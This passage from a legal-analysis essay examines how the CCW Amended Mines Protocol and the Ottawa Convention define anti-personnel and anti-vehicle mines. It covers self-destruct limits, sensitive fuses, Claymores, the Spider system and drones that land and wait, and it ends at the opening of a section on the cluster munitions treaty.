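- up to 10 may still function as mines after day 120.

If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up must disable at least 990 of them, or 99%. If a better self-destruction mechanism leaves only 100, the back-up needs to disable only 90% of them. Deactivated mines still contain their explosive, and a clearance team cannot assume that a mine it finds on day 121 has been deactivated. A farmer will probably avoid the field.

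These limits are far stricter than the earlier rules. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amended Mines Protocol* (1998) puts the typical active life of an older mine at thirty years and calculates that the protocol cuts it by roughly 99%. The report also shows that the United States, which had devised the figures, could easily meet them. In American tests of 32,000 self-destructing mines, one missed its set time, by an hour. The committee concluded that the protocol would have "little or no impact" on US forces. Other delegations had wanted the protocol to go further. Croatia's delegate regretted that the conference had lowered the required effectiveness to 90%, and Mexico's objected that the rules would eliminate cheap mines and encourage expensive ones.

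The annex requires that mines be "designed and constructed" to meet the limits, but it contains no test for showing that they do. The ICRC had asked in January how anyone would demonstrate reliability, and whether it would be by "experience alone". A 2006 draft on anti-vehicle mines recommended, as a voluntary best practice, 90% confidence that no more than 10% would fail. Statistically, a manufacturer could show this by testing 22 mines, if all of them worked. The second limit, that no more than one mine in a thousand stays live, matters more to people who return after a war, but showing it with the same confidence would require testing about 2,300 mines without a failure.

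A percentage limit on failures also does not cap the total number of mines left live. An army that lays a million compliant mines may leave 1,000 live after 120 days. The ICRC feared that commanders would regard self-destructing mines as safe and scatter them in large numbers without maps or fences.

The limits apply to every remotely delivered anti-personnel mine, but to hand-laid ones only outside fenced and monitored areas. States could postpone the limits for mines already in stock for up to nine years after the protocol took effect in December 1998, and China, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine did so. During the postponement, a remotely delivered mine needed only one of the two safeguards, self-destruction or self-deactivation. An army relying on self-destruction alone could leave 1,000 of its 10,000 mines live, with no limited-life battery to disable them later.

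### The 500-metre rule

Under the 1980 definition, any mine delivered by artillery or similar means was remotely delivered, whatever the distance. The 1996 text excludes mines delivered from a land-based launcher less than 500 metres away, if their users follow the rules for hand-laid mines. The exclusion does not cover aircraft, so a mine dropped from a helicopter at 50 metres is still remotely delivered. The exclusion probably exists because a nearby ground crew can see where its mines land and can fence the area.

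For anti-personnel mines, the proviso keeps the effect small. An army launching mines from 600 metres away must use self-destructing ones. At 400 metres it may use long-lived mines, but only inside a fenced and monitored area. The recording rules are stricter at the shorter distance, where the army must record the exact position of each mine where feasible, instead of an estimated area.

The 500-metre threshold affects anti-vehicle mines more. When remotely delivered, these mines must have, "to the extent feasible", a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up. Mines launched from less than 500 metres away are exempt from even this weak duty, and they do not have to be fenced instead. A manufacturer can therefore avoid the duty by building a launcher with a range of 450 metres, and a crew can do so by driving its existing launcher closer, though neither step makes the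 mines safer for people who later use the road.

A distance limit has an advantage over the word "primarily" because both sides in a dispute can measure it. But it also gives people an incentive to stay just within the exempt range, as training compute thresholds in AI laws do for developers. The 1996 drafters at least attached conditions to the exclusion, so a mine launched from 499 metres is still subject to some rules.

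### The talks on anti-vehicle mines, 2001 to 2006

The 1996 conference left anti-vehicle mines with few specific rules, and some states questioned even those. China's delegate declared that the protocol did not prohibit scattering anti-vehicle mines that lacked self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanisms. In December 2001 the CCW parties set up a group of governmental experts, which spent the next five years trying to agree on a separate protocol for anti-vehicle mines, which it called "mines other than anti-personnel mines".

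According to the United Nations' *Report on the Work in 2006 on Mines Other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2006), some delegations criticised the definition of these mines for its "excessive breadth" and "subjective character". Both complaints follow from the 1996 text. The category includes every mine that is not anti-personnel, so it has no clear outer limit, and whether a mine falls into it depends on what the designer primarily intended.

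The coordinator of the talks tried to answer the criticism by adding "anti-vehicle mines" to the name and a positive description to the definition. The new draft covered any mine that is not an anti-personnel mine, then added that such a mine is "primarily designed" to be exploded by armoured or transport vehicles. The two halves differ on a mine designed equally for people and vehicles. It is primarily designed for neither, so the first half includes it and the second excludes it.

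The disputes over substance were harder. Many delegations wanted binding rules on detectability and active life. One set of proposals required mines to give a signal equivalent to eight grams of iron at a depth of five centimetres. At least 90% of the mines had to self-destruct or self-neutralise within 45 days, and, as in the 1996 protocol, no more than one in a thousand could still function after 120 days. Mines inside marked areas would be exempt. Opponents argued that these rules would weaken national defence and only marginally reduce harm that was already limited. Delegations also disagreed about fuses. One draft graded eleven kinds of fuse and sensor by how easily a person might set them off, while an alternative only directed manufacturers to minimise that risk.

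Because the group worked by consensus, the coordinator first compiled only the provisions that every delegation might accept. This left out the articles on detectability and active life, which were the main reason for having a protocol. The coordinator then offered three ways to restore them: binding articles, annexes that each state could accept or refuse, or non-binding advice. Several delegations thought the annexes were promising, but others disliked the idea of "optional provisions in an optional Protocol". The review conference of November 2006 ended without agreement on a protocol.

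The need for consensus had already shaped the 1996 text. Nearly half of the 51 states at the final session supported a total ban on anti-personnel mines, according to *Third Session of the Review Conference of States Parties* (1996), but the conference adopted what the ICRC's report called "only minimal restrictions". The parties could reach agreement then through postponements and phrases such as "to the extent feasible". By 2006, the states that wanted stricter rules were asking for firm figures on the two points their opponents would not concede.

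A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so a majority vote could have produced a protocol for the willing states without binding the opponents. The consensus rule prevented this. In 2016 the UN and a Geneva demining centre were still holding informal meetings on anti-vehicle mines (GICHD, 2016), and the CCW still did not require hand-laid anti-vehicle mines to have a self-destruction mechanism.

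## The Ottawa Convention and anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off

Governments that wanted a total ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated the Ottawa Convention of 1997 outside the CCW and left the word "primarily" out of their definition of such a mine. Their ban therefore covers a mine designed for both people and vehicles. The omission does not settle whether the ban covers a mine that its maker meant only for vehicles but that a person can easily set off.

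### The wording of Article 2

Article 2 of the Ottawa Convention defines an anti-personnel mine as a mine that is "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It must also be a mine that "will" disable, injure or kill somebody.

The word "designed" can refer to what the designer wanted to achieve or to how the finished thing works. An anti-tank mine with a very light trigger is designed for tanks in the first sense, but in the second sense it is also designed to explode under a hiker's boot, because the trigger is part of its design. Most of the later argument about the convention is over what this word means.

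The words "presence, proximity or contact" cover much more than stepping on a mine. The ICRC's *Views and recommendations on improvised explosive devices* (2019) mentions tripwires and, in exceptional cases, body heat. It takes "contact" to mean touching, so the victim does not have to move the mine. The words do not cover a mine that an operator fires.

The definition's second sentence adds an exclusion that the 1996 protocol lacked. An anti-handling device does not turn a mine meant for a vehicle "as opposed to a person" into an anti-personnel mine. The closing words, "as a result of being so equipped", limit the exclusion to the anti-handling device, so a tripwire on the same mine might still make it an anti-personnel mine. A manufacturer therefore cannot exempt a dual-purpose mine by adding an anti-handling device, which Switzerland's reading of the 1996 protocol arguably allowed.

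An anti-handling device must be intended to protect the mine and must be "part of, linked to, attached to or placed under the mine". It must also go off when someone tries to "tamper with or otherwise intentionally disturb" the mine, but the definition does not require that it go off only then. Read literally, the definition therefore includes a device so sensitive that a child stumbling over it would set it off, because a soldier tampering with it would set it off too. Several negotiators wanted the word "intentionally" to exclude such devices.

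### How the negotiators settled the text at Oslo

Austria wrote the first draft in late 1996 and kept "primarily". When 111 governments met in Vienna in February 1997, they were about evenly divided on the word, according to the ICRC's history of the negotiations. Opinion then moved towards removing it, as the ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) both wanted. Austria's second draft, of 14 March, replaced it with the sentence on anti-handling devices, which follows Germany's statement of 1996. Sweden and the United Kingdom were concerned that the two treaties would now differ, but the change remained.

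The final conference opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997. Unlike the CCW, it could decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed, and only governments that had endorsed the aim of a ban could vote.

The United States wanted to keep anti-tank systems that pack anti-tank and anti-personnel mines into the same canister. It asked the conference to treat the anti-personnel mines as anti-handling devices for the anti-tank mines. The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* explains that the United States proposed adding the words "or near", so that a device could lie near the mine it protected without being connected to it. The change would have preserved three American systems.

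The other delegations refused. Those two words could have made an ordinary anti-personnel mine lawful because an anti-tank mine lay beside it, though it would have been no safer for a passer-by. The conference also rejected an exemption for Korea and a nine-year delay, and the United States withdrew from the talks. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, said the states that favoured a ban "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation. Australia proposed a different exemption, for mines whose effects could be limited to combatants, but it failed, partly because delegates believed no such mine existed or was in development.

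The American request also led other delegations to explain how they understood the exclusion. According to an account published by Landmine Monitor, the United States argued that its mixed systems were less dangerous to civilians than the anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices that the draft permitted. Canada and Norway replied that the draft did not permit such a mine if an innocent act could set it off. The next day the United Kingdom proposed that an anti-handling device could also react when someone "otherwise disturb[s]" the mine, and Norway asked to insert "intentionally". Canada, Belgium, Chile and Zimbabwe (speaking for the Organisation of African Unity) supported Norway. Sweden supported the British wording, but the United Kingdom gave way a day later.

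Stephen Goose, who wrote this account, was deputy head of the ICBL's delegation and wanted the treaty to be read broadly. He adds that on 8 September Australia asked the conference to recognise a "clear consensus" that the treaty prohibited anti-vehicle mines functioning as anti-personnel mines, and that nobody objected. The ICRC's history, written by two members of its delegation, states more cautiously that "a number of States" held that a mechanism which explodes at a mere touch is not an anti-handling device. There is good evidence that negotiators discussed oversensitive anti-handling devices, but much weaker evidence that they all agreed about tripwires or tilt rods on anti-vehicle mines.

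### The 2001 expert meeting on sensitive fuses

A sensitive fuse is one that a person can trigger by an ordinary act such as walking. In March 2001 the ICRC invited government experts to Geneva to go through the fuses of anti-vehicle mines one type at a time. These are some of the findings in the ICRC's *Report on the Technical Expert Meeting on anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses* (2001):

| Fuse | What can set it off | What experts concluded |
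|---|---|---|
| Pressure | On some mines, a weight of only 10 to 50 kg | Some wanted a minimum of 150 kg |
| Tripwire | A pull of 1 to 4 kg | Several would class the mine as anti-personnel if it has no other fuse |
| Breakwire | A footstep on the wire | It should not be the only fuse |
| Tilt rod | A push of 1.5 to 21 kg | It is hard to imagine one that works against vehicles but not people |
| Magnetic | Metal nearby | It has no need to react to less metal than a vehicle contains |

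A tilt rod is a mast that stands on the mine. Any part of a vehicle's width can push it over, whereas a pressure fuse works only if a wheel or track passes directly over it. The experts therefore accepted that tilt rods still had a military use, but they could not identify one for tripwires on anti-vehicle mines.

The 150 kg figure is based on the weight of a motorbike, the lightest vehicle an army uses, and its rider. A soldier with equipment weighs about 75 kg and the motorbike adds 100 to 150 kg, so the lightest target weighs at least 175 kg. One objection was that armies would respond to a known limit by building vehicles that put less pressure on the ground, but others thought it highly unlikely that anyone would rebuild an entire transport fleet for this purpose. A more practical difficulty is that the pressure needed to set off a mine in the field can differ greatly from the manufacturer's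 figure. Some ordinary anti-vehicle mines would also fall below the limit, since they normally need 100 to 300 kg, according to the ICRC's guide to the convention.

The experts had no comparable solution for anti-handling devices. Several thought it would be technically difficult for a device to distinguish accidental contact from an attempt to clear the mine. A tilt switch detects movement, but whether someone disturbed the mine "intentionally" depends on what they were thinking. A set of slides for lawmakers, *The Ottawa Convention on the Prohibition of Anti-Personnel Mines*, treats these devices as lawful only if innocent contact can never set them off, and few existing devices would be likely to pass that test.

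### Two readings of "designed"

The ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006) lists 22 states that considered these mines prohibited, including Australia, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Norway. It lists the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom on the other side. The lists make opinion look firmer than it was. Croatia, on the first list, had only offered to discuss the matter, and Japan and Sweden had mainly said that the CCW was a better forum for it. Most of the convention's parties are on neither list.

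The United Kingdom made the best case for judging a mine by its designer's purpose. It accepted that the convention prohibits a mine if "any part of the design purpose" is for a person to set it off. But it denied that "designed to" means "capable of", because almost any munition could explode under a person in rare circumstances. France went further and said that defining a weapon by its effects rather than its design ran counter to international law. France's claim is hard to accept, because the CCW's protocol on undetectable fragments defines the weapon by its "primary effect".

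Norway argued that removing "primarily" from the definition extended it to every mine that functions as an anti-personnel mine. But the removal shows only that a secondary anti-personnel purpose is enough, which the United Kingdom accepted. The maker of a mine with a tilt rod may have had no anti-personnel purpose at all, so the removal does not prove that the definition covers such a mine.

New Zealand conceded that the design argument "may have a literal basis" but objected that it left a "worrying loophole". A government could lay very sensitive mines and defend them by saying they were meant for vehicles. The ICRC argued that if a person can easily detonate a mine, that is a result of its "design", regardless of the maker's intent or the label on the mine. It added that the opposite reading would be absurd, since it would forbid killing someone with a small charge but allow it with a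 much larger one. An anti-personnel mine generally contains 10 to 250 g of explosive and an anti-vehicle mine 2 to 9 kg.

The ICRC's reading is the better one, as long as it keeps the word "easily", which meets the British objection about rare accidents. The reading also fits the rest of Article 2, since it would be odd to ban an anti-vehicle mine because its anti-handling device reacts to a stumble but allow one whose tripwire does the same. However, "easily" is not in the treaty, and its limits are unclear. A person can easily set off a tripwire that needs a pull of 4 kg, but it is harder to say whether the word covers a pressure fuse that needs 120 kg.

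Governments' practice did not always match their legal position. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* records that the United Kingdom destroyed 21,200 tilt-rod fuses in 1995 and 1996, before the convention existed, and that France said it had destroyed its stock. Sweden ordered its forces in 2001 to remove the tripwires from one family of mines, but it still held mines with tilt rods in 2007, according to the ICBL (2007). Slovakia was destroying 8,954 mines with tilt rods in 2004, while the Czech Republic kept its own.

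Landmine Monitor's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Antihandling Devices* (2005) complained that some parties were keeping, for use and export, mines that other parties had destroyed as anti-personnel mines. At the convention's 2009 review conference, the ICBL was still asking governments to put the majority view on record. Under Article 8, the parties can vote by majority to send a fact-finding mission to a country. Its experts could measure the force needed to set off a fuse, but they could not determine from that measurement what "designed" means.

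### How national laws changed the definition

The convention requires its parties to prevent and punish violations, and several parliaments changed the definition when they wrote it into national law. The Government of Canada's *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act* (1997) covers a mine that is "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person and is "capable of" injuring or killing someone. The word "altered" covers an anti-tank mine that a soldier has fitted with a more sensitive fuse, and "intended" covers a mine that someone uses for a purpose other than its maker's. "Capable of" replaces the treaty's "will", so a prosecutor does not have to prove that a particular mine was certain to hurt anybody.

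None of this resolves the dispute about sensitive fuses, because "capable of" applies to the injury, not to the trigger. If nobody designed, altered or intended an anti-tank mine to explode under a person, the Act does not cover it merely because a person can set it off. Canada's government regards anti-tank mines with tilt rods as anti-personnel mines, but a court could agree only by reading "designed" as the ICRC does.

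The Act also repeats "designed, altered or intended" in the exclusion for vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, so it widened the exclusion as well as the ban. Placing a mine is an offence only if whoever places it intends that a person will explode it. A soldier who lays a mine with a tilt rod to stop tanks doesn't intend that, but possessing the mine would still be an offence if it counted as an anti-personnel mine.

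Australia's 1998 Act uses similar words, and Kenya's 2015 Act has the same effect. Australia told the other parties that it distinguishes anti-personnel mines from anti-vehicle mines by function, and so treats an anti-vehicle mine as anti-personnel if contact with a person could detonate it. Governments can evidently reach different results from similar statutory language, depending on what they think "designed" means.

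Zambia's Act of 2003, which the ICRC's 2006 survey quotes, deals with the trigger directly. It classes a mine as anti-personnel if it is designed to be detonated, or "can be detonated", in any of these ways:

- by a tripwire or breakwire;
- by a weight of less than 150 kg;
- by a sensitive fuse or anti-handling device that a person can activate unintentionally.

This capability test also covers an anti-vehicle mine that takes 120 kg to set off, which very few people on foot could do. Italy's law is potentially broader, because it includes mines that someone could adapt to function like anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor notes that soldiers can fit almost any anti-vehicle mine with an anti-handling device, using common firing devices. On a literal reading, the Italian definition could therefore cover most anti-vehicle mines.

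### Improvised mines

Armed groups also make their own mines, often from everyday materials. Some governments at Oslo wanted to be sure that the convention covered these, and the drafters changed "placed" on or near the ground, the wording in the 1996 protocol's definition of a mine, to "designed to be placed". The new wording also covers mines still in a warehouse, which matters because the convention bans stockpiling.

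Australia raised improvised mines again during the talks. The ICRC's 2019 paper says that the negotiators rejected an amendment naming these mines because they thought the definition already covered them. They accepted that a device which functions as an anti-personnel mine counts as one. The parties repeated at their annual meetings in 2017 and 2018 that the definition does not distinguish between "manufactured" and "improvised" mines. A state with improvised mines on its territory therefore has to report and clear them like any others.

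In its argument from the text, the ICRC takes "munition" to mean a complete device charged with explosive, whoever built it, and "design" to refer to how a weapon normally functions. Pressure plates on improvised devices often react to 10 kg, the weight of a young child, so these devices meet the definition whether or not their makers were thinking of children. An improvised bomb that an operator sets off by remote control does not meet it.

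The ICRC also says that an improvised booby trap can be an anti-personnel mine. The United States treats a grenade on a tripwire only as a booby trap under the 1996 protocol, but on the ICRC's view it can also be an anti-personnel mine under the Ottawa Convention.

An improvised mine usually comes with no specifications or sales brochure, so an investigator has to infer its design from the device itself. The parties accepted this approach for improvised mines, but some rejected it for factory-made anti-vehicle mines. One likely reason is that armies stocked anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses and would have had to destroy or modify them, whereas few governments had improvised mines of their own to give up.

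### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the convention on 27 December 2025. The demining organisation MAG gave 10 January 2026 as the date for Finland and 20 February 2026 as the date for Poland. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) confirms that all five have now left. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

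The convention requires a departing state to explain its reasons in full. According to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), all five departing states linked their decisions to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Estonia cited "exceptional circumstances" caused by Russia's war. Lehto (2025) reported in *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* that Lithuania and Finland also planned to start producing anti-personnel mines in 2026.

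These reasons concern the ban, not the definition. A government that wanted only anti-vehicle mines with tilt rods could have stayed in the convention and adopted the Czech position, much as the United States stayed in the missile regime and reinterpreted its rules on drones. The five governments wanted the option of using mines that everyone agrees are anti-personnel mines, which the convention bans under any reading of "designed". Their departure suggests that the definition is clear in its central cases.

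The convention's lack of exceptions partly explains the withdrawals. At Oslo one state proposed allowing the use of mines "under exceptional circumstances for its national security", and the others rejected this because it would have undermined the whole treaty. The convention also forbids reservations, so a government that wants anti-personnel mines for even one stretch of border has to withdraw completely.

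A state also has to leave the convention before a war, because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the state is engaged in an armed conflict. Ukraine, which was already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention instead, arguing that circumstances had changed fundamentally since it joined. Delval and Rogers find this argument hard to sustain, because the convention is meant to restrain the use of these mines in war.

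The restrictions in the CCW's amended mines protocol, and the word "primarily" in its definition, now matter again for any of the five states that is still a party to it.

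## Mines fired by an operator and weapons that can switch modes

Governments disagree about how to describe an anti-vehicle mine with a sensitive fuse, which has only one trigger. Other weapons let the soldier who sets them up choose between two triggers. The best known is the Claymore, a mine that throws fragments in one direction. An operator can fire it on seeing an enemy, or a soldier can attach a tripwire and leave. The Ottawa Convention allows Claymores fired by an operator but bans those fired by a tripwire.

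### Why the trigger changes the category

Article 2 uses the words "exploded by the presence, proximity or contact" in its definitions of both a mine and an anti-personnel mine, as Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine* shows. A command-detonated Claymore mine is therefore not legally a mine, because it explodes when an operator fires it. If the same weapon is fitted with a tripwire, it "meets the definition of an antipersonnel mine", according to Human Rights Watch's *Claymore-Type Mines* (2004).

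The CCW's amended mines protocol draws a similar line. The Lieber Institute's *Déjà Vu* explains that Claymores without tripwires, which the United States has sent to Ukraine, count as "other devices" under the protocol and are less restricted than anti-personnel mines. The protocol even lets an army use Claymores with tripwires outside a fenced area for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays close by and keeps civilians out.

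The word "designed" makes the Ottawa rule harder to explain. According to Human Rights Watch's *Claymore-Type and OZM-72 Command-Detonated Mines* (2006), Claymore-type mines are "designed to be capable of being both" command-detonated and victim-activated, and manufacturers often pack the parts for both. Even the United Kingdom, which read the definition narrowly, accepted that a secondary anti-personnel purpose is enough to meet it. On that reading, a Claymore packed with a tripwire is already an anti-personnel mine in its crate, and the convention bans stockpiling such mines as well as using them.

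States parties treat the Claymore as lawful until someone uses it with a tripwire. This has let armies keep a weapon they valued, but it fits poorly with the treaty's definition, which depends on how a mine is designed rather than how it is used.

### What states did with their stocks

Human Rights Watch asked parties to permanently remove the means of victim activation and to instruct their forces about the law. The chairs of the convention's committee on the subject made the same request and urged governments to report their stocks voluntarily, as Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Claymore and OZM-72 Mines, Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2007) records. Governments had no legal duty to report them, as Human Rights Watch's *Claymore Mines* (2002) acknowledged.

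Some governments responded by altering the mines so that only an electrical signal could fire them, and others destroyed the tripwire parts. Lithuania, Moldova, New Zealand and Sweden described such measures in their official reports. Belarus decided to convert more than 200,000 OZM-72s, Soviet-designed mines that spring up from the ground before exploding. Latvia disclosed that it had directional mines of the Soviet MON series and promised "to not use them as antipersonnel mines". Nicaragua removed 121 MON mines from its list of mines kept for training, reasoning that the convention did not restrict them.

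Belarus's decision and Latvia's promise reflect different ideas of what the convention requires. Belarus committed to changing the weapons, which an inspector could check by opening a crate. Latvia's promise concerns its soldiers' conduct, which nobody can check until they deploy the mines.

Human Rights Watch's *Claymore-Type Mines* (2003) listed 20 parties known to keep these mines. The 2006 survey, which also counted the OZM-72, listed 28, and the number reached 30 a year later. The increase probably came more from new disclosures than from purchases. In 2006 another 29 parties said they had none, and 95 had not declared whether they did. Of these, 51 had declared that they held no anti-personnel mines, but Human Rights Watch warned against assuming that this covered Claymores. A government that doesn't regard a Claymore as an anti-personnel mine could honestly leave it out of the declaration.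 The convention now has 162 parties, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), so the old survey is at best a rough guide to present stocks.

### Evidence from Ukraine

Russia has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Six of the models it lists can be set off by either an operator or the victim: the MOB, four mines of the MON series and the OZM-72. The report describes each as prohibited when the victim sets it off through a tripwire or a seismic fuse, which reacts to ground vibrations.

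The list records which modes each model offers, but not which mode the soldiers chose at each site. A photograph of a MON-50 in a field establishes the mode only if it also shows how the mine was to be fired, and a crater provides even less evidence. Identifying the model is enough to classify a pressure mine such as the PMN-4. Russia is not a party to the Ottawa Convention, so for Russia the mode matters mainly under the CCW protocol, which binds both countries.

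Ukraine is a party to the convention, although it claims to have suspended it. ICBL-CMC cite a video from May 2025 in which a Russian soldier describes an OZM-72 with a motion-detecting fuse, which Ukrainian forces had allegedly dropped from a drone. ICBL-CMC could not verify where the mine fell. If the account is accurate, someone fitted an old mine with a trigger that was not among its original options. The mine would then explode because of a person's "presence" or "proximity", so Article 2 would cover it even without a tripwire.

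### The Spider munition

Spider is an American system of grenade launchers that soldiers place around a position and connect to a laptop. Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider* explains that when a person touches one of the tripwires, the launcher normally signals an operator, who decides whether to fire. The operator may be up to four kilometres away if the system uses a relay. In this arrangement, contact with the wire does not explode the munition by itself.

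Spider's original design also had a "battle override" mode, in which the launchers fired automatically when someone touched a wire. With the override on, Spider would meet the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine. Defense Industry Daily noted that this would be a problem under the convention, but that the United States had not joined it.

The Army had its own reasons to care about the distinction. It planned to use Spider in place of persistent landmines, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, and first sent it to units in fiscal year 2009. StrategyPage (2016), a military news site, reports that the automatic mode "was removed, officially anyway, for political reasons". That report alone would be thin evidence, but Lieutenant Colonel O'Neal Williams, an Army product manager, said much the same that year. In *US Army tests Spider 1A* (Gourley, 2016),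 he said that under the national landmine policy the Army no longer had victim-activated anti-personnel mines, and that a person "has to actually press the button".

Neither account establishes whether the Army removed the mode from the equipment or only disabled it. Human Rights Watch's standard for Claymores was permanent removal, which is hard to apply to a networked weapon like Spider. An army can make a Claymore safer by destroying its tripwire, but Spider needs its tripwires to alert the operator. Its lawful mode differs from the prohibited one in that the system waits for a command. If a setting merely hid the override, Spider would still have both modes but would look the same to an inspector as a version without the override.

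C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018) calls Spider "the landmine that isn't" and accepts the Army's distinction between Spider and a landmine if a human remains in control and soldiers collect the munitions afterwards. Collection matters to people who later farm the land, but the Ottawa definition does not depend on it.

Having a human operator can also do little to protect civilians in practice. StrategyPage points out that animals set off the tripwires too, so troops need to watch the area and check what is there. One control station can handle 84 launchers. An operator who presses the button at every alert without looking gives a passing farmer no more protection than a tripwire mine would, yet the munition still counts as command-detonated. The Ottawa definition classifies a mine by what triggers it and sets no standard for how carefully an operator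 must decide to fire. The general rules of IHL partly fill this gap by requiring attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants.

### Drones that land and wait

Both sides in Ukraine drop mines from drones, but this does not change the mines' legal category because, as ICBL-CMC state, the ban applies however mines are delivered. Just Security's *Russia's Drone-Dropped Landmines Threaten Human Lives and Hard-Won Humanitarian Protections* likewise treats drones as another way to lay mines, alongside rockets and placement by hand.

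A drone that carries an explosive, lands beside a road and waits is harder to classify. RSI Europe's *Waiting drones*, a page promoting the tactic, says that an operator has to act only when a target appears. Published concern in 2025 and 2026 has mainly been about mines that drones drop, and no authoritative body seems to have decided whether a waiting drone can itself be a mine. The answer has to come from the text of Article 2, under which a mine must be a "munition" that is "designed to be placed" on or near the ground and to be exploded by a person or vehicle.

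Some armed drones are not munitions. The ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes armed drones as remotely piloted aircraft, and an expert quoted by Swissinfo calls drones "just a delivery mechanism". Both descriptions suit a drone that drops a bomb and flies home, but they are a poorer fit for a one-way drone, which carries its charge into the target and is destroyed in the explosion. A one-way drone also fits the ICRC's reading of "munition" as a complete device charged with explosive. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), which contains Ukrainian guidelines, defines an unmanned system as "a type of weapon, military or special equipment", which leaves open whether a drone is a munition.

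The word "placed" probably does not exclude a drone that lands and waits for a target. Mines dropped from aircraft count as mines although no soldier positions them, and "other surface area" in the definition would include a rooftop. A waiting drone takes off before it explodes, but the OZM-72 mine also leaves the ground first. The words "designed to be" before "placed" are a greater obstacle. They extended the ban to stored mines but may narrow it for drones, because most small attack drones are built to fly straight at a target, and landing one to wait is the pilot's choice. A manufacturer that sells a drone specifically for ambushes would have more trouble arguing that it was not designed to be placed.

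In most cases, whether a weapon counts as a mine depends on what triggers it. If a pilot watches through a drone's camera, chooses a target and flies the drone into it, the pilot has carried out the attack. Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, told Swissinfo that the person who controls a drone and decides to target must ensure compliance with IHL. The phrase "contact of a person" makes better sense as a description of a victim who comes to the weapon than of a weapon that a pilot steers into the victim. Otherwise it would also cover artillery shells that explode when they hit someone, and nobody calls those mines.

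Isegoria's *These perch-and-wait ambushes are interesting for what they do not show* discusses one such ambush, in which operators used three waiting drones against a single light vehicle. It is unclear whether the drones flew to the site or were carried there. The difference could matter under the CCW protocol, even for a piloted drone, because the protocol defines "other devices" as ones placed by hand. A drone that a soldier carries to the roadside might qualify, but an identical drone that flew there would not.

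The classification changes if software replaces the pilot. RSI Europe quote a developer who expects future waiting drones to use computer vision to tell military equipment from civilian objects. These are the likely results under the Ottawa Convention:

| Device | What starts the attack | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting drone with a pilot | The pilot's decision | Not a mine |
| Waiting drone that attacks people by itself | Its sensors detect a person | Anti-personnel mine, if its design includes waiting on the ground |
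| Waiting drone that attacks only vehicles by itself | Its sensors detect a vehicle | Anti-vehicle mine, on the same condition |
| Pressure mine that a drone has dropped | A person steps on it | Anti-personnel mine |

A weapon can be both an anti-personnel mine and an autonomous weapon. The best argument against calling the self-directed drone a mine is that it selects a target, whereas a mine only reacts. Anderson and colleagues used this difference to distinguish mines from autonomous weapons. But Article 2 does not limit how complex the reaction can be. The Russian POM-3, which reacts to vibrations, is undisputedly a mine, and a camera that responds to a human shape also detects "presence".

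The dispute about sensitive fuses would arise again with a drone that attacks only vehicles. If its software often mistakes a person pulling a cart for a vehicle, the drone would probably count as an anti-personnel mine under the ICRC's reading of "designed", but not under the British one.

### Which modes the law should count

Suppose a manufacturer sells a loitering drone that by default needs a pilot's approval to attack, but can attack people on its own if the user changes a setting. Its legal status depends on whether the law counts only the mode in use, every mode available to the user, or also disabled modes that the user could restore.

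Judging a weapon by the mode in use is fair to a careful operator, who should not be liable for a setting they never turned on. It is also close to how states treat Claymores. But a weapon in storage has no mode in use, so this approach cannot support a ban on stockpiling. It is also hard to enforce on the battlefield, as the evidence on MON mines in Ukraine shows, because investigators often arrive after the explosion, when they can no longer see which trigger was used.

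Classifying a weapon by its available modes solves the storage problem. A Claymore would be an anti-personnel mine only if it were packed with a tripwire. This is the better reading of "designed to be exploded", and it gives governments a reason to do what Belarus did. The drawback is that an army may have to alter thousands of weapons it never intended to use with a tripwire.

A ban that counted every mode a user could restore would be too broad. It would cover ordinary hand grenades, because a soldier can fit a tripwire to one, and the Italian definition of a mine already has a similar problem with anti-vehicle mines. The word "altered" in Canada's statute is a narrower solution because it makes whoever changes the weapon liable and leaves the unmodified weapon lawful.

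That works well when restoring a mode takes tools, parts and effort. It works less well when the user only has to change a setting, as with Spider's override or an AI agent's automatic-approval option. A drafter could treat a mode as available unless the manufacturer has removed it in a way an ordinary user cannot reverse. The manufacturer might still restore it with a software update, so the rule would also have to cover updates.

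## The cluster munitions treaty and its exclusion for weapons with sensors

The Ottawa Convention bans a mine because its trigger responds to a person. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, by contrast, exempts certain weapons partly because each of their explosive charges can use sensors to find a vehicle and fire at it without a further command from the crew.

### What counts as a cluster munition

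A cluster munition is a bomb, shell, rocket or similar container that scatters smaller explosives called submunitions, usually in the air. One attack may release hundreds or many thousands of them, according to *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a United Nations introduction to the treaty. They land over too wide an area for the attacker to spare civilians, and many fail to explode and later kill people as landmines do. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025. Of the victims whose status was known, 87% were civilians.

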